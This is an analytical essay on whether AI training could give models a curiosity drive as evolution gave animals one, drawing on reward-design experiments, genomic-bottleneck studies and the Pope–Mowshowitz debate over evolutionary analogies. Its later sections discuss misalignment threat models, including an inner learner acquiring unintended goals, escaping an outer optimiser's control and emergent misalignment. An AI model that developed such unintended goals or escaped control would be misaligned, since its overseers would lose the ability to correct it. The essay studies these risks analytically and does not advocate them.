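Here A is a learning agent, R is the set of reward functions it could have, and P is a distribution over environments E. An agent with reward function r produces a life history h in its environment, and the fitness function F scores that history. The formula selects the reward function that gives the agent the highest score on average. The agent has no access to F and learns only from r, much as an animal learns from its reward circuitry.

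One candidate reward function in R rewards fitness itself, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse than that one. The experiments were needed to find out how much better it does and what it rewards.

The box experiment took place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners and stayed there for the agent's whole life. The agent could move, open a box or eat. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. Fitness counted only the food eaten. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

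In one condition, food was available throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps, and the best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. A hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 at the moment a box opened, and slightly less than zero at other times. The reward for eating was 0.3 or 0.7, depending on whether the other box was open.

In another condition, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did in that time could directly raise its fitness. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes, giving −0.01 when a box came open and −0.05 at most other times when the agent was hungry. With this reward, agents spent the empty half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food arrived, they already knew where to go and what to do, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes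 led to food.

The strength of the reward also mattered. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they didn't stop to take the food. Singh and colleagues found a similar balance in a world where thirsty agents could not eat. The best reward included a small penalty for thirst, although fitness counted only steps without hunger. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so often that they neglected to eat.

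The box world models play more closely than curiosity. The candidate rewards could depend only on hunger and the boxes, so the search could not have found a reward for gaining information. The experimenters also made play useful by choosing the rate at which boxes closed so that visiting both would beat waiting at one. The experiment shows that an optimal reward can be given for things that do not count towards fitness, but it does not show how often natural environments would favour such a reward.

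A foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to curiosity. An agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only once it reached the worm's square. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent planned its moves using a model of the world that made predictions from its current observation alone, so it had no record of which corridors it had already checked and kept expecting food where it had found food before.

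This time the reward could include a term 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The term is largest for things the agent has not done recently. The best reward gave it a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating. Over lives of 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate about 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate about 60, and agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one.

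The drive in this experiment fits the definition of a terminal drive unusually well, because it is part of what the agent is rewarded for and does not fade as the agent learns. Researchers often speed up learning with temporary extra rewards designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Such a reward wouldn't have helped here, because the worm kept moving and the agent's model never became adequate, so the agent had to keep exploring all its life.

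### Compensating for a learner's limits

The food-only agents failed because of a defect in how they represented the world, and the exploration reward compensated for it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by varying how limited the agent was. In their version of the worm world, the agent could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest plan it needed was eight steps. For each planning depth, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for actions not taken recently.

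The exploration reward helped a great deal when the agent could plan ahead, but by fewer than eight steps. At some of these depths, it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. An agent that couldn't plan at all acted at random, so no reward made any difference, while one that could plan eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need goals different from its designer's. This matches Samuelson and Swinkels's result for a fully informed agent, and Good's reasoner wouldn't benefit from the extra reward either.

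The exploration reward was only a partial substitute for better thinking. For the version with a hidden worm, Sorg and colleagues also built an agent that kept track of which corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful agent with the best reward function ate 0.075, about two-thirds as many.

A learner's limits can also favour the opposite of curiosity, because investigating helps only if the learner can make sense of what it finds. In another world from the same paper, the shortest route to the food passed through a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart and kept making wrong predictions. The best reward included a heavy penalty for places where the agent's predictions kept failing and a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. Agents with this reward explored a little at first and then took the long way round. They ate more than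 six times as much as agents rewarded only for eating, which kept going in and out of the room.

### When a bonus beats the calculation

The two foraging patches show what an animal gains or loses by having a drive. Suppose inspecting a new patch uses 1 unit of food. A calculating animal works out what each inspection is worth and inspects only if the value is more than 1 unit. A curious animal gets an inner reward equivalent to 2 units from inspecting any new patch, so it always inspects without calculating. At the patch described earlier, where inspection is worth 2.1 units, both animals inspect and each gain 1.1 units. If calculating takes any time or energy, the curious animal does better.

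The curious animal loses its advantage when many new patches are poor. Suppose that some of them have only a 5% chance of paying 12. A look at one of these is worth 0.05 × (12 − 5) = 0.35, and the curious animal loses 0.65 each time it pays 1 for it. Let f be the share of new patches that are promising, and k the average cost of doing the calculation. Per new patch, the curious animal gains

1.1f − 0.65(1 − f),

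while the calculating animal gains 1.1f − k. The drive is therefore better whenever k is greater than 0.65(1 − f). If 80% of new patches are promising, calculating has to cost only 0.13 units for the drive to win. If only 20% are, the curious animal loses 0.30 per patch on average and would do better never to look at all.

So far the calculating animal has known the true odds. If it has to learn them, it may give up on new patches too early. Suppose every patch is of the promising kind, and the animal judges the odds by what it has found so far. There is still about a one-in-three chance (0.7³ = 0.34) that its first three patches are all empty. It may then conclude that new patches are worthless, stop inspecting them, and so never discover its mistake. Over the next fifty patches it would end up with 55 fewer units of food. Good's reasoner would avoid this by recognising that three patches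 are little evidence, and by counting what it would learn from each look about later patches. An animal that can't reason this way is better off with the bonus.

Samuelson and Swinkels explain some fears in a similar way. Someone who eats a bad mushroom will probably only get ill, and will learn to avoid it. But someone who wrongly believes that a swamp is free of snakes may not discover the mistake until a fatal bite. Selection should therefore instil a stronger fear of snakes than of mushrooms, even if the mushrooms are more dangerous. In both the swamp and the foraging trap, the animal needs an inborn push because experience won't correct its error in time.

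A drive also helps when looking has benefits the animal can't foresee. Suppose a look at a new patch also teaches it things that will be worth 1 unit later, on average. The true value of looking is then 3.1 units, but the animal estimates 2.1. If looking requires giving up 2.5 units, the animal walks past and misses a net gain of 0.6. Adding an inner reward of 1 to its estimate would exactly correct the error. An animal that already counted the later benefits would be worse off with the same reward, because it would give up as much as 4.1 units for a look worth 3.1.

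A rough estimate plus a bonus may describe real animals better than a pure calculation or a flat bonus. A flat bonus would not explain why macaques cared more about early news when more water was at stake, and Good's reasoner would not have given up any water to get the news early, as the macaques did.

### Which conditions a trained network could meet

The case for a drive depends on the learner having too little experience, planning too poorly to use the experience it has, or being unable to foresee how its information will be useful. A neural network in training may meet some of these conditions, but not to the same degree as an animal.

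Of these reasons, a short life is the least likely to apply to AI models. According to Singh and colleagues, rewarding only eating would have been enough if their box-world agents had lived long enough in an unchanging world and had adequate learning algorithms. Training gives a network far more attempts than an animal gets in its life. A single task can still resemble a short life, because the model has a limited number of steps to find out how an unfamiliar system works. But gradient descent can use results from many such tasks to adjust how much the model investigates, so the model does not have to learn this afresh each time.

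The argument from weak planning applies mainly to the early stages of training. A network that can't yet plan may earn more reward by investigating habitually, and training could strengthen the habit before the network can estimate what information is worth. The planning experiment doesn't show what happens to such a habit as planning improves, because Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, whereas a network keeps the same parameters and any habits they contain.

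The condition most likely to hold for a capable model is that information has uses it can't foresee. A model repairing a large program can't know which file will explain the fault, so opening a few extra files may often help. But the model can allow for this without a drive if it knows how much extra looking tends to help and adds that amount, as an ordinary belief, to its estimate of how useful looking will be. An animal might need several lifetimes to learn that average, but a network can learn it from thousands of tasks. Reward in training also usually depends on the result of the current task, so information that would only help in a later, separate task earns no reward. Natural selection did favour behaviour with such delayed benefits, provided they came within the animal's lifetime or helped its relatives.

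The experiments with optimal rewards also depend on a restriction unrelated to the learner's abilities. The search over rewards could influence behaviour only by changing what the agent found rewarding, and the agent had to learn everything else. The method of search does not seem crucial. Instead of testing thousands of rewards, Barto (2010) used gradient ascent, which changes the reward function step by step in the direction that raises fitness, and again found rewards that worked well in the box and thirst worlds. But a process that could adjust the agent's behaviour directly might not need to work through a drive. Natural selection faced a similar restriction to the extent that a genome could not specify the behaviour itself.

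## What a genome can and cannot specify

Animals may have evolved a general drive to explore partly because a genome has no room for exact instructions on what to investigate and when.

### Too small for a wiring list

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. A complete wiring list would have to name the neuron at the far end of every synapse, and picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. The list would therefore need

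10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made the same comparison with slightly different round numbers and called the mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

This is only a crude bound, because a rule can be far shorter than the thing it produces. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Much of the cortex seems to consist of many copies of one basic circuit, which a genome would need to describe only once. So the bottleneck limits how irregular the inborn wiring can be, but hardly limits its size. Irregular detail in an adult brain beyond what the genome can hold must come from experience or chance.

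Some animals have no such bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome could also have been longer, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times its size. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because short wiring rules are more likely to work in circumstances that no ancestor faced.

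Even in mammals, the genomic bottleneck allows very specific behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The genome can therefore specify more than general drives, so its small size can't be the whole reason curiosity is so general.

### A network grown from a smaller one

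In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much skill remains after this kind of compression. They used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. The small network takes the binary labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the large network's weights.

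The researchers first trained the large network on its task for a few steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network started the next round from this imperfect copy. In the first experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. They wanted to know how well the large network would then do "at birth", before any further training.

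A network for recognising digits had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version of it that was 94% accurate "at birth", before any training of its own. With 613 parameters, a compression of 1,038 times, accuracy at birth was still 79%, against 10% for guessing. A network that sorts colour photographs into ten categories lost more accuracy. When compressed 92 times, it scored 76% at birth, compared with 89% after full training. For the video game BeamRider, performance at birth stayed close to a trained network's at compressions of up to about 3,500 times.

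Compression sometimes favoured solutions that carried over to new conditions. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Without compression, it often learned odd ways of moving, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With only 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the start, and when the researchers raised gravity by 50%, it adapted faster than the uncompressed cheetah. But in another test, a genome trained on recognising digits slightly slowed the learning of a new task, recognising clothes.

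*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that generated weights performed as well as directly trained ones and had a much simpler structure. Neither result shows how evolution works. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent and used what the large network had learned to update its genome, which does not happen in animals. Their compression also fell far short of 580,000-fold. However, they calculate that the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger brains should compress further.

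In these experiments, skill at a particular task passed through the bottleneck. The small networks encoded how to recognise a digit or shoot down a ship, and contained nothing like a reward for learning. A tight limit on size favours regular, reusable wiring, but that limit alone does not make selection work through wants.

### How fast selection can fill a genome

How much information selection has had time to put in the genome depends on how many bits it can add per generation, and cannot be inferred from the genome's capacity.

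*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) recounts a long dispute about this rate. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at 1 bit per generation. He defined a generation as the time in which a population doubles. If selection then removes half the population, the genome gains 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Worden's limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species in which each pair has n offspring, so four offspring allow 1 bit and sixteen allow 3. He counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species with an even mix of blue and brown eyes gains 1 bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed.

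The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If the bits start out random, individuals differ from the average by on the order of √G. Removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount, and sexual recombination restores the variation for the next generation. Worden puts the human genome at about 10⁸ bits for this purpose, so MacKay's limit would be around 10,000 bits per generation. Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd, because enzymes work in chains and an organism with one broken link does not get most of the benefit.

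Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information, D, by how far selection has shifted the likely outcomes of evolution away from what would have happened without it. In one generation,

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the individuals' expected numbers of offspring are, and the brackets denote an average.

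This bound is N times the early ones, but selection can approach it only by acting weakly on each gene. Suppose a helpful variant appears in one individual. Without selection, it would spread to the whole population with probability 1/N. If only that individual bred, the variant would be certain to spread, but all the inequality in reproduction would go toward favoring a single variant. Slightly improving the odds of many variants at once yields up to N times as much information for the same inequality in reproduction.

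Hledík and colleagues give an example with N = 10,000, k = 2 and an average C of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 75 megabytes in a million generations, about a tenth of the human genome. They doubt that this much information accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

The amount of DNA that selection preserves can greatly overstate the information that selection has created. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) note that selection now protects at least 7% of human DNA against change, which naively suggests 49 megabytes of information, or the text of about 80 books. But in their model, where the effect of every base depends on all the others, a population with genomes of 5 million bases stops evolving after only about 17 helpful mutations, because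 any further single change would do harm. Selection then protects all 5 million bases, although nearly all of them are still random. Another estimate, which circulated among AI safety writers, had a different flaw. Yudkowsky calculated in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that copying errors limit meaningful human DNA to 25 megabytes, but withdrew the figure when a simulation of sexual reproduction contradicted it.

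Worden gives a low estimate for brains alone. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations, and if selection added a tenth of a bit of brain design in each, the total is at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is about two books on Peck and Waxman's scale.

The genome's 1.25 megabytes of brain design, or two books' worth, could still specify a great many drives. Byrnes, who criticised the evolution analogy in 2021, has guessed that the human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. A few thousand lines would easily fit in that space. The limited space therefore explains why genes can't list an adult's desires one by one, but not why an inborn drive should be as general as curiosity.

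The rate of selection helps explain which drives could evolve. Worden considers an innovation that needs 40 bits of new design. The chance that an individual has all 40 by luck is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so the innovation has to evolve in small steps that are each beneficial. In his example, ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%, take about 1,300 generations. A liking for new things can evolve in such steps, but machinery for calculating the value of information may give little benefit until all its parts work together.

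### Signals with a fixed address

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a different limit, which concerns where concepts are located in the brain. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns, but nobody can say before training which parts of the network will encode it. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly.

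Turner argues that genes are in the same position with respect to a brain. People learn what death is, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person. Genes can't wire those neurons to a fear circuit if nothing in early development distinguishes them from other neurons. He applies the argument to thoughts about gaining power, about family and about being cheated, and concludes that genes can't directly reward or punish any of these thoughts.

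Genes can use signals that arrive at predictable places. Nerve fibres from the eye always enter the brain by the same route, so a genome could specify a crude detector for cute faces near the start of that route and connect it to the reward circuitry. On Turner's account, inborn motivation consists of fairly simple circuits like this, and people build more elaborate values on top of them by learning.

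Genes might get around this problem if a concept always formed in the same place relative to others, because they could then specify a circuit that reads from that place. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently. A circuit that read from the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, and if caring about other people depended on that circuit, they would care less. Turner first put the chance that genes have direct access to several such thoughts at 4%, then raised it to 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

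Indirect routes are more promising. A newly hatched duckling follows roughly the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. Its genes need to specify only a crude detector and a period in which to use it. The method can go wrong, as when a duckling follows a person. Hunger offers another route. Bodies regulated their energy supply long before complex brains existed, so a new learning system could take its goals from existing signals. Turner's limit therefore applies to direct wiring, and how much it matters depends on how many learned concepts have a crude stand-in that genes can specify.

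### Why novelty would be cheap

A drive to seek surprise needs no concept of what the animal is surprised about. A brain that learns to predict its senses must already register the difference between what it predicted and what arrived, since this is what it learns from. If x is the incoming signal and x̂ the prediction, a crude curiosity reward would be

r = r₀ + b|x − x̂|,

where r₀ is the reward from everything else, such as food, and b sets the strength of the curiosity. To install it, genes would have to specify a connection from a region that computes errors to the reward circuitry, and the value of b. The same connection would work for an odd noise, a strange object or, in humans, a distant galaxy.

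Novelty is nearly as simple for a genome to specify. Many neurons respond less to something the more often it has appeared, so a strong response can signal that a thing is new. The zona incerta plays a similar role in mice and monkeys, which fits the idea that such signals have a fixed location in the brain. Early information about water would not require a learned concept either, because dopamine neurons already compare rewards with expectations.

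A drive for useful information would be much harder to install. It would need a circuit that detects whether an answer could change what the animal does, which depends on the animal's learned plans and beliefs. Turner's limit predicts a drive that is largely insensitive to usefulness, like that of the macaques that gave up water for information they couldn't act on. A learned liking for signals of good news would also be insensitive to usefulness, so this prediction is not unique to his account.

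The simplest version, a reward for every prediction error, can't be quite right, because an animal with that reward would stare at flickering leaves, which never become predictable. Macaques and human infants attend most to moderate surprise. Selection must have added something, perhaps a reward for errors that shrink as the animal learns. This would still need no concept of any particular object, so the genome could specify it with far less information than a list of things worth knowing.

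### What the heritability of values shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that accounts like Turner's leave too much to learning. His main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. It is a ratio of variances:

h² = V(genetic) / V(total).

Miller says that human values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He would expect heritability to fall if genes only set up a crude reward system before birth and experience determined the rest. He also cites brain-imaging studies that find genetic influences on structure and function in all areas of the brain, including the cortex, where most learned concepts would be.

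Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, replied that heritability should rise if inborn rewards are combined with learning. People with different reward circuitry will come to like different ideas and ways of life, but only after encountering them. In his example, a girl might have an inborn disposition to find authoritarian ideas appealing, yet show no sign of it during a sheltered childhood in which she never encounters them. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she is much more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Inborn rewards can also change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty. Byrnes accepts that the large-scale layout of the cortex is mostly inborn. Genes may therefore bias which kinds of pattern each area learns without supplying the patterns.

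This reply refutes the argument from heritability, because heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how genes act or how many drives are inborn. If everyone had exactly the same inborn curiosity, the heritability of curiosity could be zero.

Miller's second objection is harder to dismiss. Selection requires no understanding of how to build a trait, because it only spreads the variants that do best. If genes could produce only what they can locate, he argues, there would be no spines or retinas. Turner and Pope, who developed the wider theory together, answered that they meant a constraint on the available mechanisms, namely that an inborn circuit has trouble connecting with a concept that forms later. A spine is a poor counterexample to that, since it does not form by learning. But Miller is right that selection can produce a mechanism without any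 insight, and the duckling has one that attaches an inborn drive to something learned. Genes can therefore probably attach drives to some learned concepts, but this takes extra machinery that a reward for surprise does not need.

### How much a network can hold

Developers store and copy a trained AI model's parameters directly, rather than growing the model from a compressed description of them, so the comparable figure to the genome's 775 megabytes is the amount of information those parameters can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this amount by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text a model reads, and each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model could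 predict them only by memorising them.

The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the sequences with the help of the trained model. This saving was the amount the model had memorised. As they added sequences, it rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The measurement is a lower limit on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

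Estimates of how much a model can store per parameter depend on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the 3.6-bit figure alongside an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on made-up facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. In a different experiment with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8. Under any of these estimates, a model with a trillion parameters could hold far more than the human genome. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold 450 gigabytes, about 580 times as much as the genome, and at 0.8 bits about 130 times as much. Both figures assume that results from far smaller models scale up.

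Even so, large models have to compress. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is more than 500 tokens for every bit of capacity. In their own experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely on general patterns. A network, like a genome, is therefore under some pressure to find short rules that cover many cases. The pressure is much weaker for a description of motives, which would need little of the model's capacity if Byrnes's guess of thousands of lines for inborn rewards is roughly right.

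Gradient descent also avoids Turner's problem. It adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's effect on the loss, so it can act on a learned concept wherever that concept has formed. Training can therefore tie investigation to particular things the model has learned to recognise. A model that repairs software might learn to read the error log after a crash and ignore it after a successful test, without acquiring a general drive to read logs or seek information.

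The genomic bottleneck may explain why evolved drives are so general, but it doesn't imply that training will also produce general drives. Training could still produce them, because a network has room for a general urge to investigate as well as hundreds of narrow habits, and the general urge might be easier to learn. A large capacity also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn fine distinctions. The training signal has to supply them, and a single score at the end of a long task carries very little information about which of the model's many investigations were worth making.

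## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

The third premise of the argument from curiosity is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. But writers on AI safety disagree about which part of training to compare with selection, and each answer leads to a different prediction about curiosity.

### One level or two

Animals are the result of two-level optimisation, in which an outer process shapes a learner and the learner then does its own learning in an inner process. Let g be an animal's genome, e its experience and w the connections in its adult brain. Then

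w = Learn(g, e),

and selection favours genomes whose brains lead to more descendants. Selection can influence w only by changing g, and when the animal dies, w disappears with it. Gradient descent normally has no such intermediary, because it changes a model's parameters directly.

In the evolutionary comparison, gradient descent corresponds to selection, a model's parameters to a genome, and a single task or conversation to a lifetime. During the task, the model adapts by in-context learning, responding to what it has read and done so far while its parameters stay fixed. If this comparison is right, training could build a curiosity drive into the parameters even though no developer rewarded curiosity.

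A rival comparison likens gradient descent to an animal's learning during its life. The developers then correspond to evolution, because they write the learning algorithm and choose the reward. A model would have the equivalent of inborn curiosity only if developers included it in the reward. Without that, it could still learn to value information because information often came before reward, as starlings and pigeons may have done.

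The comparison with selective breeding treats developers as breeders, who decide which animals succeed and in what conditions. It predicts that models will have as much curiosity as developers select for, along with any side effects of the traits developers choose.

### The case for comparing training to a lifetime

Byrnes sets out the lifetime comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the training code that engineers wrote. A person's learning corresponds to running that code, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained program's moves. No program corresponds to natural selection, because engineers wrote the training code themselves.

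He expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations, and people invented every well-known learning algorithm. Automated search works best for programs that need little compute and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If every trial took months, an automated search would get so few results that it could only adjust some settings in a design people had already made.

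Pope built on this in 2022 with an argument about values. Selection, he wrote, did not act on human values directly. It acted on people's learning processes and reward circuitry, and each person's values then grew out of these and the person's surroundings. Anyone who knows all three learns nothing more about that person's values from evolution:

P(values | circuitry, learning, environment, evolution) = P(values | circuitry, learning, environment).

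In statistical terms, the nearer causes "screen off" the more distant one. Pope concluded that the best guide to a model's values is how people's values relate to what they have found rewarding. People who grew up loving dogs, for example, generally don't want a future without dogs.

The equation is convincing for an individual's values, but it doesn't show that evolution is irrelevant to curiosity. If curiosity is inborn, it is part of the circuitry, which the equation takes as given. Explaining how an optimising process built curiosity into a brain as an end still requires looking at selection. Screening off makes that question irrelevant to AI only if developers write the counterpart of the circuitry themselves, and defenders of the evolutionary comparison dispute that they do.

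Pope also argues that human learning provides more and better evidence than human evolution. Billions of people have slightly different brain circuitry and upbringings, while the human species evolved only once. Researchers can experiment on human learning today, but they can't rerun human evolution and know little about which pressures shaped it. Finally, he thinks evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. No ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, so ancestors couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. This last reason doesn't affect the argument from curiosity, because animals can differ in how much they like new things without a concept of novelty.

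*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution produces a phenotype, the general form and behaviour that a genome tends to lead to, whereas a training run produces one particular model. A genome may be unable to guarantee that every adult wants some abstract thing regardless of upbringing, even though some adults do. The nearest equivalent in AI would be trying to get a well-behaved model by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings, which nobody does.

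In weighing the evidence about how a training criterion relates to the resulting values, Pope also gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and 36% to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and machine-learning experiments. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered" and later said he had moved "quite a lot" of weight to machine-learning results, but didn't give new figures.

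### A billion updates to one

Pope estimated the gap between the two levels in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain updates its connections only twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each update that selection makes to the genome. When the generation dies, the mix of genes in the population has changed slightly, and everything its members learned is lost unless they passed it on through culture. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome. Pope thinks this explains humanity's sudden leap in capabilities.

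To copy this process, developers would have to build a learner whose goals did not include what they wanted, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without intervening. Pope thinks this would be a terrible way to build a capable system, let alone a safe one. Researchers have tried milder versions, including a method of meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly, that used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop. Later work removed almost all of that loop and got about the same performance.

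Pope also objects to the idea that evolution trained humans on the savannah and that modern life tests how they behave outside their training. On this view, people learn throughout their lives, so someone born today is a new learner with different experience, not a system trained in the past and moved to new surroundings. This explains well why people now want things their ancestors never heard of, but it works less well for inborn drives. If a circuit in the zona incerta makes new objects attractive, selection shaped that circuit under ancestral conditions, and it now operates in a world of video games and news feeds.

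### What happens when learning stops

The lifetime comparison also has a weakness, since people never stop learning, while developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Byrnes pointed out this difference in 2021, comparing people with the language model GPT-3. A person's brain changes as they work on a problem, and without those changes they would be like an amnesiac, whereas GPT-3 answered questions with its parameters fixed.

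Animals generally lose interest in a signal once food stops following it, because they keep learning. A released model has no equivalent process. If training gave it a preference for information, later fruitless searches would not change the parameters behind that preference. The model might stop searching within a task when its searches proved pointless, but it would start the next task with the same tendency. Curiosity that a model learned the way animals learn values could therefore persist like an inborn drive.

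Training can also change a model's behaviour more widely than recent rewards usually change a person's character. The essay that proposes the breeding comparison mentions emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

Another way to choose between the comparisons is to look at what people have learned from them about neural networks. In an online discussion, defenders of the evolutionary comparison pointed out that species lose structures they no longer need, much as networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks, and that species adapted too closely to one niche resemble models that overfit their training data. A critic replied that it is easy to find parallels afterwards, whereas brains had inspired successful designs in advance, including networks that process images in local patches and agents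 that replay stored experience. This record favours the lifetime comparison in general, but a comparison can help people design networks and still be a poor guide to the networks' motives.

### Whether evolution still counts as evidence

Pope also argued that once people understand why humans made their leap, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, they have no reason to cite evolution at all when forecasting the pace of AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He imagined a history in which civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that such a history would lead people to expect less trouble from AI, so the actual history must be some evidence of trouble.

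Bayes's theorem shows what the two disagree about. Applied to curiosity, let H be the hypothesis that optimising processes in general turn useful means into ends, and let E be the discovery that animals have a curiosity drive. Finding E multiplies the odds on H by

P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose curiosity had a 95% chance of evolving if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. Someone who began with even odds on H should become about 83% confident in it after learning that curiosity evolved. But if causes peculiar to evolution would have given curiosity an 80% chance even if H is false, the same person should move only to about 54%. Pope argued this way in his reply to Mowshowitz. He put the probability of humanity's leap at close to 1 whether or not any general tendency exists, so the leap could not be evidence of one.

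Whether this reply applies to curiosity depends on how far the causes of curiosity were specific to evolution. Training has no close counterpart to a genome's difficulty in specifying what is worth knowing, but a model, like an animal, can be unable to plan well or foresee the uses of information, at least for part of training. Animal curiosity is therefore some evidence about models, though weak.

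Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's conditions for repeating the human outcome were too strict. He argued that an inner process could escape control without anyone deliberately creating it and without a billionfold advantage, as long as it was better than the outer process at the relevant things. Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a leap with the same causes as humanity's, and accepted that misalignment could have other causes. The argument from curiosity does not need a billionfold gap either. Sorg and colleagues found a useful exploration reward using agents that could plan only a few steps ahead.

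### Mutation can follow the gradient

One common objection to the evolutionary comparison is that selection stumbles blindly while gradient descent calculates which way to go. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that this difference can vanish. Their procedure "mutates" a network by adding a small random number to each parameter. If the loss U falls or stays the same, it keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. Let x stand for the parameters and σ for the typical size of a mutation. As σ shrinks, the average path of the network approaches

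dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U(x),

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Mutations are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, but the procedure rejects more of those that raise it, so the network drifts downhill.

The proof is exact only for vanishingly small mutations and for the average over many runs, since any single run also includes random fluctuations. It also concerns only a single network. Whitelam and colleagues state that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection is more complicated still, because it involves competing populations and mutations of developmental programs.

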